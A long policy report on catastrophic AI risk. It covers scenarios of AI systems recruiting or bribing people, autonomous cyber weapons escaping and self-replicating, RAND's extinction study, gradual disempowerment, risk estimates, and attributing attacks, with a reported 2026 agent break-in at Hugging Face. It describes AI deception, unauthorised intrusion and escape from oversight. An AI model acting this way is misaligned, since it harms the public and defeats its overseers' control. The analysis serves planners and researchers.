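An AI system may be able to get people to do what it cannot do itself. In one scenario in Apollo's table, from researchers at Google DeepMind, a coding assistant copies itself onto other computers, steals billions of dollars, and uses the money to bribe people to approve all its code, however useless. Anyone who tries to stop it finds their bank account empty and faces harassment online. In the scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the escaped AI contacts terrorist groups and helps them with biological weapons. Neither AI needs to be very persuasive, because the first pays its helpers and the second picks people who already want to do harm.

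Many of the people helping an AI would not need to know who they were working for. The AI could pose as an ordinary employer and hire a courier, a bookkeeper and a technician for jobs that each look harmless. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar on a small scale during British government tests, when it invented a second person to vouch for its code.

But every recruit might also reveal the plot. Recruits get frightened, boast or ask for more money, and even a clever organiser can only partly prevent this. If each of ten recruits has a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is about 60 percent. With 50 recruits, it is about 8 percent. Hiding the purpose from recruits improves these odds because they cannot reveal it, but it also limits what the AI can ask them to do.

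AI systems might also influence people on a large scale without anyone planning it. In one scenario, an email assistant gradually makes its users more nervous about writing to each other and easier to offend, and years pass before everyone notices. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at $6.3 billion a year, assuming that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder rises by one percentage point. The assistant's makers could have caught the problem by asking users how they felt about their email.

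### Autonomous cyber weapons

Governments might build dangerous AI systems. Dubber and Lazar define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous system that plans and carries out cyber operations. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed one, but they expected states to build them for two reasons. Threatening a rival's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful means of coercion. An autonomous agent could also retaliate after an enemy had killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. They call this a "cyber dead hand", after the Cold War idea of automatic nuclear retaliation, and think it would appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. States that fear falling behind might deploy such agents before testing them fully.

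A software agent built for attacks could escape during development, or its makers could lose control of it when a deployment goes wrong. It could then copy itself to other networks, because it was designed to or because copying helps it complete its mission, and keep attacking the kind of target it was built to attack. Dubber and Lazar compare losing control of an autonomous tank to an industrial accident, because a malfunctioning tank soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither.

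They thought AI was weakest at decision-making. AI tools could already help with each earlier stage of an intrusion, but an agent working alone would also have to decide what to do once inside, and agents had managed this mainly in simplified competitions. The July attack makes that weakness look smaller, since the agents chose their own targets, though a military network would probably have been harder to get through.

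Dubber and Lazar reply to the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for war, where an enemy will feed them misleading data. They argue that network traffic follows exact formats and is much easier to interpret than a battlefield. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 did more than $14 billion of damage, though each had only a few hundred kilobytes of code and could not adapt. The worms are good evidence that great damage does not require intelligence, but weaker evidence for lasting loss of control, because defenders can stop such worms by fixing a single flaw.

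Defenders might not notice an AI model's large files moving between networks. Thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without anyone noticing in time to stop them. An agent could also limit these transfers by putting full copies of the model on a few powerful machines and only small programs elsewhere.

Finally, states could ban such weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and showing inspectors the flaws a state exploits would make those flaws useless to it. Software also leaks, as the NSA's hacking tools did when a group called the Shadow Brokers released them. Dubber and Lazar add that a ban might make defenders complacent. This is less convincing, since a government can sign a treaty and still pay for its defences.

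An autonomous weapon could start a crisis without escaping. In the US-China scenario, also by Kalra and Boudreaux, an American military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches signal-jamming drones. Nobody dies, but China responds quickly, both sides mobilise AI-directed systems, and neighbouring states deploy their own with little supervision. Skirmishes become common and trade routes close. The estimated cost of $5.5 trillion is the midpoint of two existing estimates for a conflict over Taiwan and excludes the direct cost of fighting.

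The step from skirmish to wider conflict is doubtful, because the scenario assumes that leaders on both sides fail to order their systems to stand down, even though they would have time to do so. Nuclear-armed states have also signalled that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions, which would prevent the worst outcome if they hold to it. But the experts in the Federation of American Scientists discussion thought even short-lived autonomy might create new problems of control, escalation and attribution.

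### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 a three-person team at RAND examined whether an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

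They tested three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Disease.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team nevertheless judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.
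- **Climate change.** People could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. The team could not rule out extinction through industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. An AI would have to arrange the production of several hundred million tonnes of them without international monitors noticing.

The team concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and keep quiet, and continue without people to maintain it. Vermeer thinks an AI that couldn't do all four would fail, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI capable of all four, perhaps unintentionally.

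In a reply posted on LessWrong, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that an AI would not need to hurry, because once it had taken control from humanity it could keep control and carry out any plan. The group also argued that past genocides needed no advanced technology. This is a fair answer to the point about isolated communities, since an AI in secure control could eventually find them. The AI would still face the earlier difficulty of gaining permanent control and then keeping its own power stations and chip factories running without human workers.

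Extinction is a very high threshold for a defence ministry to use when judging threats from AI. Vermeer calls a nuclear war started by an AI "cataclysmic" even though he expects survivors. A state could also collapse long before a disease had killed 99.99 percent of its people.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI systems would do nearly everything better and more cheaply than they do. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in human extinction, and unlike the RAND team, they do not think an AI would need to aim for it. Institutions that no longer depended on people might stop providing for them.

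States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because a state cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more. A government needs people to work, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers and police. States have paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed a skilled workforce and a motivated army. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders.

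AI could remove a government's dependence on its citizens one part at a time. American workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Under a flat tax on all income, they would supply about 60 percent of the revenue. If AI did most of the work and their share of income fell to 10 percent, they would supply only 10 percent, and the government would lose little revenue if it neglected their health and education. If AI also ran surveillance and autonomous military units, the government would have less reason to fear a mutiny or an uprising. And if AI drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI to understand their rights.

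Societies could hand over work and decisions to AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. People also have less reason to spend years learning skills they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the shift.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, elections still take place, people may be richer than they are today, and crime may be low. But politicians depend on AI for advice, drafting and administration, and voters have little effect on what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can pay more for them, and the state treats people as a nuisance to manage.

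#### The comparison with oil states

Oil-rich states are a partial precedent for states funded by taxes on AI profits. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Citizens who pay no taxes tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

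The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because those states still need people as soldiers, police and officials. However, Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work. But Norwegians still pay high taxes and do nearly all the country's work, so Norway does not show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

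#### Objections and replies

New technology has always destroyed some jobs and created others, and AI might do the same. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could take over the complex ones too. Their argument depends on AI replacing people in this complex work. If people remain better at a substantial share of valuable work, or if voters insist on human judges, officers and officials, the state will go on needing them.

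A government could also tax AI and share out the proceeds. This would deal with poverty, but citizens would still lose influence because they would live on payments from a government that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual checks and balances, in which the state regulates companies and public opinion restrains the state, may not be reliable because influence can work in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from automation would have similar means and motives.

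According to the gradual disempowerment account, society as a whole could move away from what people want even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. This distinguishes it from every scenario that begins with a misaligned AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for both assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote for a while, and they can strike or riot, so a government might slow automation long before it could do without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat such efforts, since a country that gives up the benefits of AI may become weaker than one that does not. Neither side can point to a close precedent, and the outcome probably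 depends on whether rival states can agree on common limits.

Dubber and Lazar make a more practical complaint, that accounts like this one show a catastrophe is conceivable but give governments little to act on. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest measures, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. But they admit that limits on AI would mostly buy time, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

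### How attack and disempowerment differ

| | Attack by an AI system | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to months once it begins | Probably years or decades |
| Visibility | The damage is obvious, but the preparation and the culprit may not be | Each step is public, but the combined effect is hard to see |
| Reversibility | People can usually contain it, sometimes at enormous cost | Easiest at the start, and harder as people lose influence |

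The distinction between sudden and gradual harm is not absolute. An AI that works from inside a laboratory might prepare for months, and a gradual process can end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes many smaller disruptions that weaken a society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. No single AI system causes this outcome, so there may be no system to blame or switch off.

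Governments have agencies that watch for attacks, but few are responsible for noticing when citizens lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would be useful but ambiguous, because a rising share for AI could mean either that people are losing influence or that they are getting more done. Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment from their scenarios because it is so uncertain, but they warn that any loss of control may happen gradually and that people may be unable to tell when it happened.

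Reversing a gradual process could cost as much as recovering from an attack. In the scenario about automated companies, people can still shut the companies down, but doing so would cause decades of economic dislocation. Stix and colleagues based their $16.7 trillion estimate on the fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression, and they consider even that too low.

The two dangers can also make each other worse. A state that puts AI in control of its power grid, ministries and army gives a misaligned system more to attack with, and after some years the state may have few people left who know how to run them without AI.

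## How likely is it, and what should planners do with the numbers?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe that no person intended. Published estimates run from under 0.1 percent to 25 percent or more, partly because experts disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. Planners can still decide whether some measures are worth paying for by working out how much each would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost.

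### The international assessment

Bengio and colleagues give no probability of loss of control in their international report of February 2026, the closest thing to an official scientific view. Some experts, they write, consider extreme outcomes implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find even human extinction plausible. The two groups disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous".

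The report's judgement that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods was soon outdated. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack for several days. The gaps the report listed in the evidence remain. Few researchers have modelled in detail how people might lose control of AI, and there is no agreement on how dangerous a model must be to need mandatory safeguards. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a subject that needs more research.

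Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they issued an interim update in October 2025 because yearly publication is too slow. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* covers another update, from that November. Both came out before the February report, and no update appears to have followed the break-ins of summer 2026. A mid-September Associated Press article, published in The Korea Times as *AI industry debate*, described those break-ins but still relied on the February findings.

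### What each estimate measures

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its latest survey, it asked how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a sizeable minority gave high figures. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. About 10 percent of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

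The wording of the questions also affects the answers a great deal. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of forecasting ordinary questions. The organisers hoped that debate and prize money would lead the two groups to agree, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that on most risks they did not. In May and June 2026, just before the Hugging Face attack, the institute asked a different panel about disasters of several sizes and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

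The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasoning and revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives that study's definition of a catastrophe and the extinction figure from the 2022 tournament. Most of the personal estimates below come from The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*.

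| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | This century | Near 3% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 | Median 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
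| AI experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Delphi panel of 272 experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Five years | At least 10% in 18 of 24 risk areas |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI eliminates all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
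| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI | Human extinction from AI | Next decade | 10% |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | AI destroys humanity | No date | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

Hardly any of these figures isolates the risk from an AI system acting without direction. The Delphi panel's risk areas include unemployment and the use of AI in weapons. The 2026 panel most often expected its 50-death event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and either could happen without an AI pursuing a goal of its own. Carlsmith's estimate comes closer to isolating this risk because it multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises about power-seeking systems.

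Some recent warnings do not include a probability. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In October, after the summer's break-ins, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Planners can infer little about the probability from this share of respondents, since someone who put the chance at 2 percent might also call it very plausible.

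### Why the figures cannot be averaged

Averaging 62 percent for an event that kills 50 people with 3 percent for human extinction gives 32.5 percent, which is not the probability of any event. Amodei's figure cannot be included in an average until someone defines "really, really badly".

Estimates of the same outcome for different periods are also hard to compare. Hubinger's 10 percent covers ten years, while the tournament's 3 percent covers 78. His estimate is about three times as high in total, but if each risk is spread evenly over its period, the yearly rates are about 1.05 percent and 0.04 percent, and his is about 27 times as high. This conversion assumes a constant yearly risk, which Hubinger did not claim. If his yearly rate held until 2100, the chance of extinction by then would be more than half, but he may think that most of the danger falls in the next few years.

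The 2026 panel put the chance of mass death at 1 percent if AI improves slowly and 5 percent if it improves rapidly. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the overall chance at 3 percent. Someone 90 percent sure of rapid progress would put it at 4.6 percent.

Planners can combine estimates when the questions are compatible. The same experts said that if the 50-death event ever happened, there was a 50 percent chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25 percent chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these by their 62 percent estimate for the event gives roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031, which are more useful dates for a defence budget.

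### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known sceptical position in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to have its full effect, because someone has to turn each new ability into a product and organisations then have to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people, which leaves time to find faults.

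Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system that plans brilliantly can do little harm if people restrict its permissions, monitor it and can shut it off. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, because customers avoid products that misread instructions. An AI so literal-minded that it would seize the world's resources to make paperclips would probably have failed at much simpler jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events or established theory to base them on. They do not regard AI as safe. Later in 2025 they published a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and agreed with them that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems.

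Much of what has happened since fits their view. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says that AI improved very fast, as predicted. He questions the separate prediction that it would transform the world, asking where the growth and job losses are. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey in which 14 percent of workers used generative AI every day and 6 percent used agents.

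The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiologists would be obsolete within five years. In remarks quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gives two reasons he was wrong. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the profession on one former student who only read scans. He was roughly right about what the machines would learn to do, but he misjudged how that would affect radiologists' jobs. A forecast that AI will overpower a state depends on many more such inferences from what AI can do to what will happen as a result.

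Critics have also often dismissed the warnings as a way for AI companies to advertise their products or obtain favourable regulation, The Straits Times notes. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* argued in March 2026 that forecasts of imminent AGI had been badly wrong and had given the companies free publicity. Security specialists who responded to Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover raised more practical doubts, pointing to the variety of the world's networks and the compute that a swarm of agents would need.

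The argument from slow adoption mainly covers AI that people have chosen to use. It is a good reason to doubt that an AI will soon run most power grids, but an attacker needs only the ability to carry out the attack and a way into the system. Hugging Face, for example, had not adopted the agents that broke into it.

The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor describe work only if someone switches them on, and OpenAI was not monitoring its models' reasoning during the July tests. Supporters of the normal-technology view can answer that OpenAI has since fixed this, and that aviation and other industries also became safer by learning from accidents. That is convincing for accidents of this size, but people who worry about loss of control fear that a sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody able to learn from it.

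The charge of marketing is more plausible against a chief executive than against Coxon, who resigned, or the more than 1,000 AI company staff who signed a petition in July calling for a way to slow development. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not refute it. Marcus's complaint about AGI forecasts is weaker than it was in March. In the October poll, 22.3 percent of the researchers thought AGI already existed, although 52.4 percent thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

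### Which forecasters have earned trust?

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

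The researchers who gave the 10 percent estimate of extinction or disempowerment made one of the largest forecasting errors. In the same survey, their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to score and included his own. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a narrower check, found that forecasters did better, with median predictions for that year mostly close. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, which is especially relevant to security planners. The median prediction there was 20 percentage points too low.

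Experts also forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6 percent. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, experts more so.

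None of this shows whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Short-term skill might not carry over because forecasters can learn from benchmark results every few months, while nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Whether a catastrophe happens also depends on how governments and companies respond to earlier warnings.

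A good forecasting record can mislead. In the tournament, always predicting that nothing would change did better than the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The same rule would correctly predict no AI catastrophe until the first one happened.

Planners can still use the record on capabilities. It justifies preparing for the panel's rapid-progress case rather than its slow one, and taking company leaders' technical forecasts seriously while allowing up to three times as long for them to come true. Planners should also widen any range they are given. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure of. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right.

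### Deciding without an agreed probability

A measure is worth its cost when the reduction in probability, multiplied by the loss, exceeds that cost. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year and guards against a $10 trillion loss, which is between Apollo's figures for a US-China conflict and for a security AI that locks staff out of hospitals, ports and banks. The programme breaks even if it cuts the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points a year ($10 billion divided by $10 trillion), for example from 0.5 to 0.4 percent.

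The table gives the break-even reduction, in percentage points a year, for other costs and losses.

| Annual cost | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| $10 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $100 billion | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

People who disagree about the danger can often agree on the cheaper measures. Suppose one official puts the chance of the $10 trillion loss at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.02 percent. To halve that chance, the first should be willing to pay up to $50 billion a year and the second up to $1 billion. Both can approve a programme that costs $500 million a year. Their disagreement matters for one that costs $10 billion a year, which the second official should reject even if it removed the danger completely.

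If the programme has other benefits, it can break even with a smaller cut in risk. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the $10 billion programme also prevented a tenth of those losses, its net cost would fall to $7.9 billion and its break-even point to 0.079 percentage points. A government that counts only its own country's losses would need a larger cut in risk. If a quarter of the $10 trillion loss fell on that country, the programme would have to cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points to break even, leaving out any savings from crime.

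### Where the calculation fails

People can use the calculation without agreeing on the total risk, but they still have to estimate how much a measure would reduce that risk, and they may simply invent a number. They cannot correct it from experience, because a disaster with a 0.1 percent yearly chance happens about once in a thousand years, and no government will see enough of them to tell whether its programme worked.

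Forecasting skill may not help much here either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It also reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Planners need to forecast what a measure would cause, which is harder still. Governments tend to add safeguards when danger is rising, so the years with the most safeguards could also be the most dangerous, even if every safeguard helped.

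The Delphi panel did attempt such a forecast. With cost-effective mitigation, it expected the number of risk areas with more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to fall from 18 to five. The forecast is only informed judgement, and it does not estimate the effect of any single programme.

Very large losses make the problem worse. At Apollo's figure of $543.5 trillion for human extinction, the $10 billion programme needs to cut the yearly risk by only about 1 in 54,000. Hardly anyone could prove that a proposal falls short of that, so almost any proposal would pass. The same calculation could even be used to justify opposite policies, such as halting AI development in case a system escapes and speeding it up in case a hostile state develops advanced AI first. One of these policies presumably raises the risk, but the calculation doesn't show which one.

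Different agencies may also claim credit for the same reduction in risk. If the yearly risk is 0.3 percent and five agencies each promise to cut it by 0.1 percentage points, the promised cuts add up to more than the entire risk. A finance ministry should assess their programmes together.

Irreversible losses are also difficult because multiplying probability by loss treats permanent disempowerment like any other large loss. A state that has lost control of its territory for good cannot later recover or correct its policy. Small yearly risks add up too, so a 1 percent risk each year becomes about a 40 percent chance over 50 years. Both points favour acting before the evidence is complete, particularly through measures that a government could reverse if the danger proved smaller than feared.

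Some risk-governance frameworks deal with this by setting a ceiling on acceptable risk. IDM notes that many of them class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally make mitigation mandatory. A ceiling keeps a government from weighing a permanent loss against a budget item, but it still depends on the disputed probability, because someone has to judge whether the risk is above 10 percent.

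## How would a government recognise an attack by an AI system?

A government could probably tell within days that AI agents had carried out an attack, but it might take much longer to find out whether anyone had ordered it. The victim's computers hold evidence of what the intruder did, but evidence of an order is usually in the instructions and records held by whoever was running the AI. The operator could be a foreign government, a criminal, or a company that hasn't noticed anything wrong.

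### Why the traces look alike

Attribution, or establishing who or what carried out an attack, is slow even when the attackers are human. Investigators compare the intruder's tools, servers and working hours with those in earlier attacks, and ask who stood to gain. AI agents weaken most of these clues. They work around the clock, so their hours don't point to a time zone, and they can write new tools for each job. Identifying the model may not help much, because a spy agency, a criminal gang and a safety tester can all use the same one.

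AI agents have already carried out break-ins for a state-linked group, for a lone operator, and without being told to. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 targets. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki page, compares this with a seven-week campaign against nine Mexican government targets, which a single operator ran with two AI platforms. Investigators have not tied that operator to any state. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

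SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the July attack was new in its speed and autonomy, but not in its techniques. An investigator who sees familiar techniques used at machine speed can infer that an AI was involved, but not who, if anyone, was behind it.

The agents' route also hid their origin. Like human hackers, they attacked from a system they had taken over, in this case an application belonging to another company's customer, so the trail from Hugging Face led first to a bystander.

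The most useful clue in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the intruder's choice of targets. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told *The Wall Street Journal* that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests. That is good evidence that the intruder was not an ordinary thief, but a foreign intelligence service might also want such data.

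A state's admission that its AI agent had attacked without orders might not settle the matter either. Any state caught attacking another would have an obvious reason to say this, and nobody could check it without the state's own records.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise shows why the difference matters. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players needed no preparation. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

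In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country, and there were reports of similar attacks abroad. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

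The main finding of Smith and colleagues is that players wanted incompatible responses depending on who they thought was responsible.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
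| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. If they confronted China over an attack by a rogue AI, they would lose the partner they most needed and might start a war. If they cooperated with China after a Chinese attack, they would give it time and perhaps reveal how American defences worked.

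Waiting for better evidence also had risks. Players in every run worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. The pressure to act would therefore be strong in the first few days, when players knew least about the attacker.

### What the players asked for

One way round the problem is to begin with no-regret measures, steps worth taking whichever explanation proves true. The players identified three:

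- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

Hugging Face took similar steps in July before it knew who had attacked it. It closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced stolen credentials. These steps would have made sense against a criminal or a foreign state too.

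"No-regret" measures can still do harm. Isolating a data centre also cuts off the hospitals and banks that use it, so a government could regret doing it unnecessarily. Players asked for estimates of the social and economic effects of their emergency measures. They also doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors.

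The players also wanted capabilities that the government would have to build before a crisis:

- a way to shut down particular machines, working with the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad
- rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, to establish who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate
- options for deterring other states from taking advantage of the crisis
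- means of counterattacking the rogue agents
- communications that the agents could not have compromised
- backup systems for critical services such as finance, food and health care
- a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI

Some of these measures would be useful in any large cyberattack. Backup systems, for example, would help just as much after an attack by China or a terrorist group.

The players also asked for plans to communicate with the public, organise international cooperation quickly, shut down vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic effects on residents, keep developing AI for cyber defence during an attack, and set rules of engagement for this new kind of opponent. They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

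### What the exercise left out

Four runs are too few to show how governments usually behave, and RAND changed the scenario slightly between them. Most of the players were analysts from RAND or other research organisations.

| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

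Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth run, so the first three mainly reflect analysts' views. But players in all four runs, including the one with only officials, said cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, so that part of the finding does not depend on the analysts.

The scenario also assumed that rogue agents could spread around the world and take over factories, so the exercise is not evidence that such an attack is possible or likely. RAND chose to focus on loss of control because the potential harm is so large, even though it is unclear how control would be lost.

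The exercise did not test attribution, because at the start of the second turn the organisers told the players who was responsible. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack themselves.

### Four days in July

The Hugging Face break-in was a real-world test of attribution. When Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, it had correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system, which seemed to be built on security-research software. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model powered the agents or who was running them.

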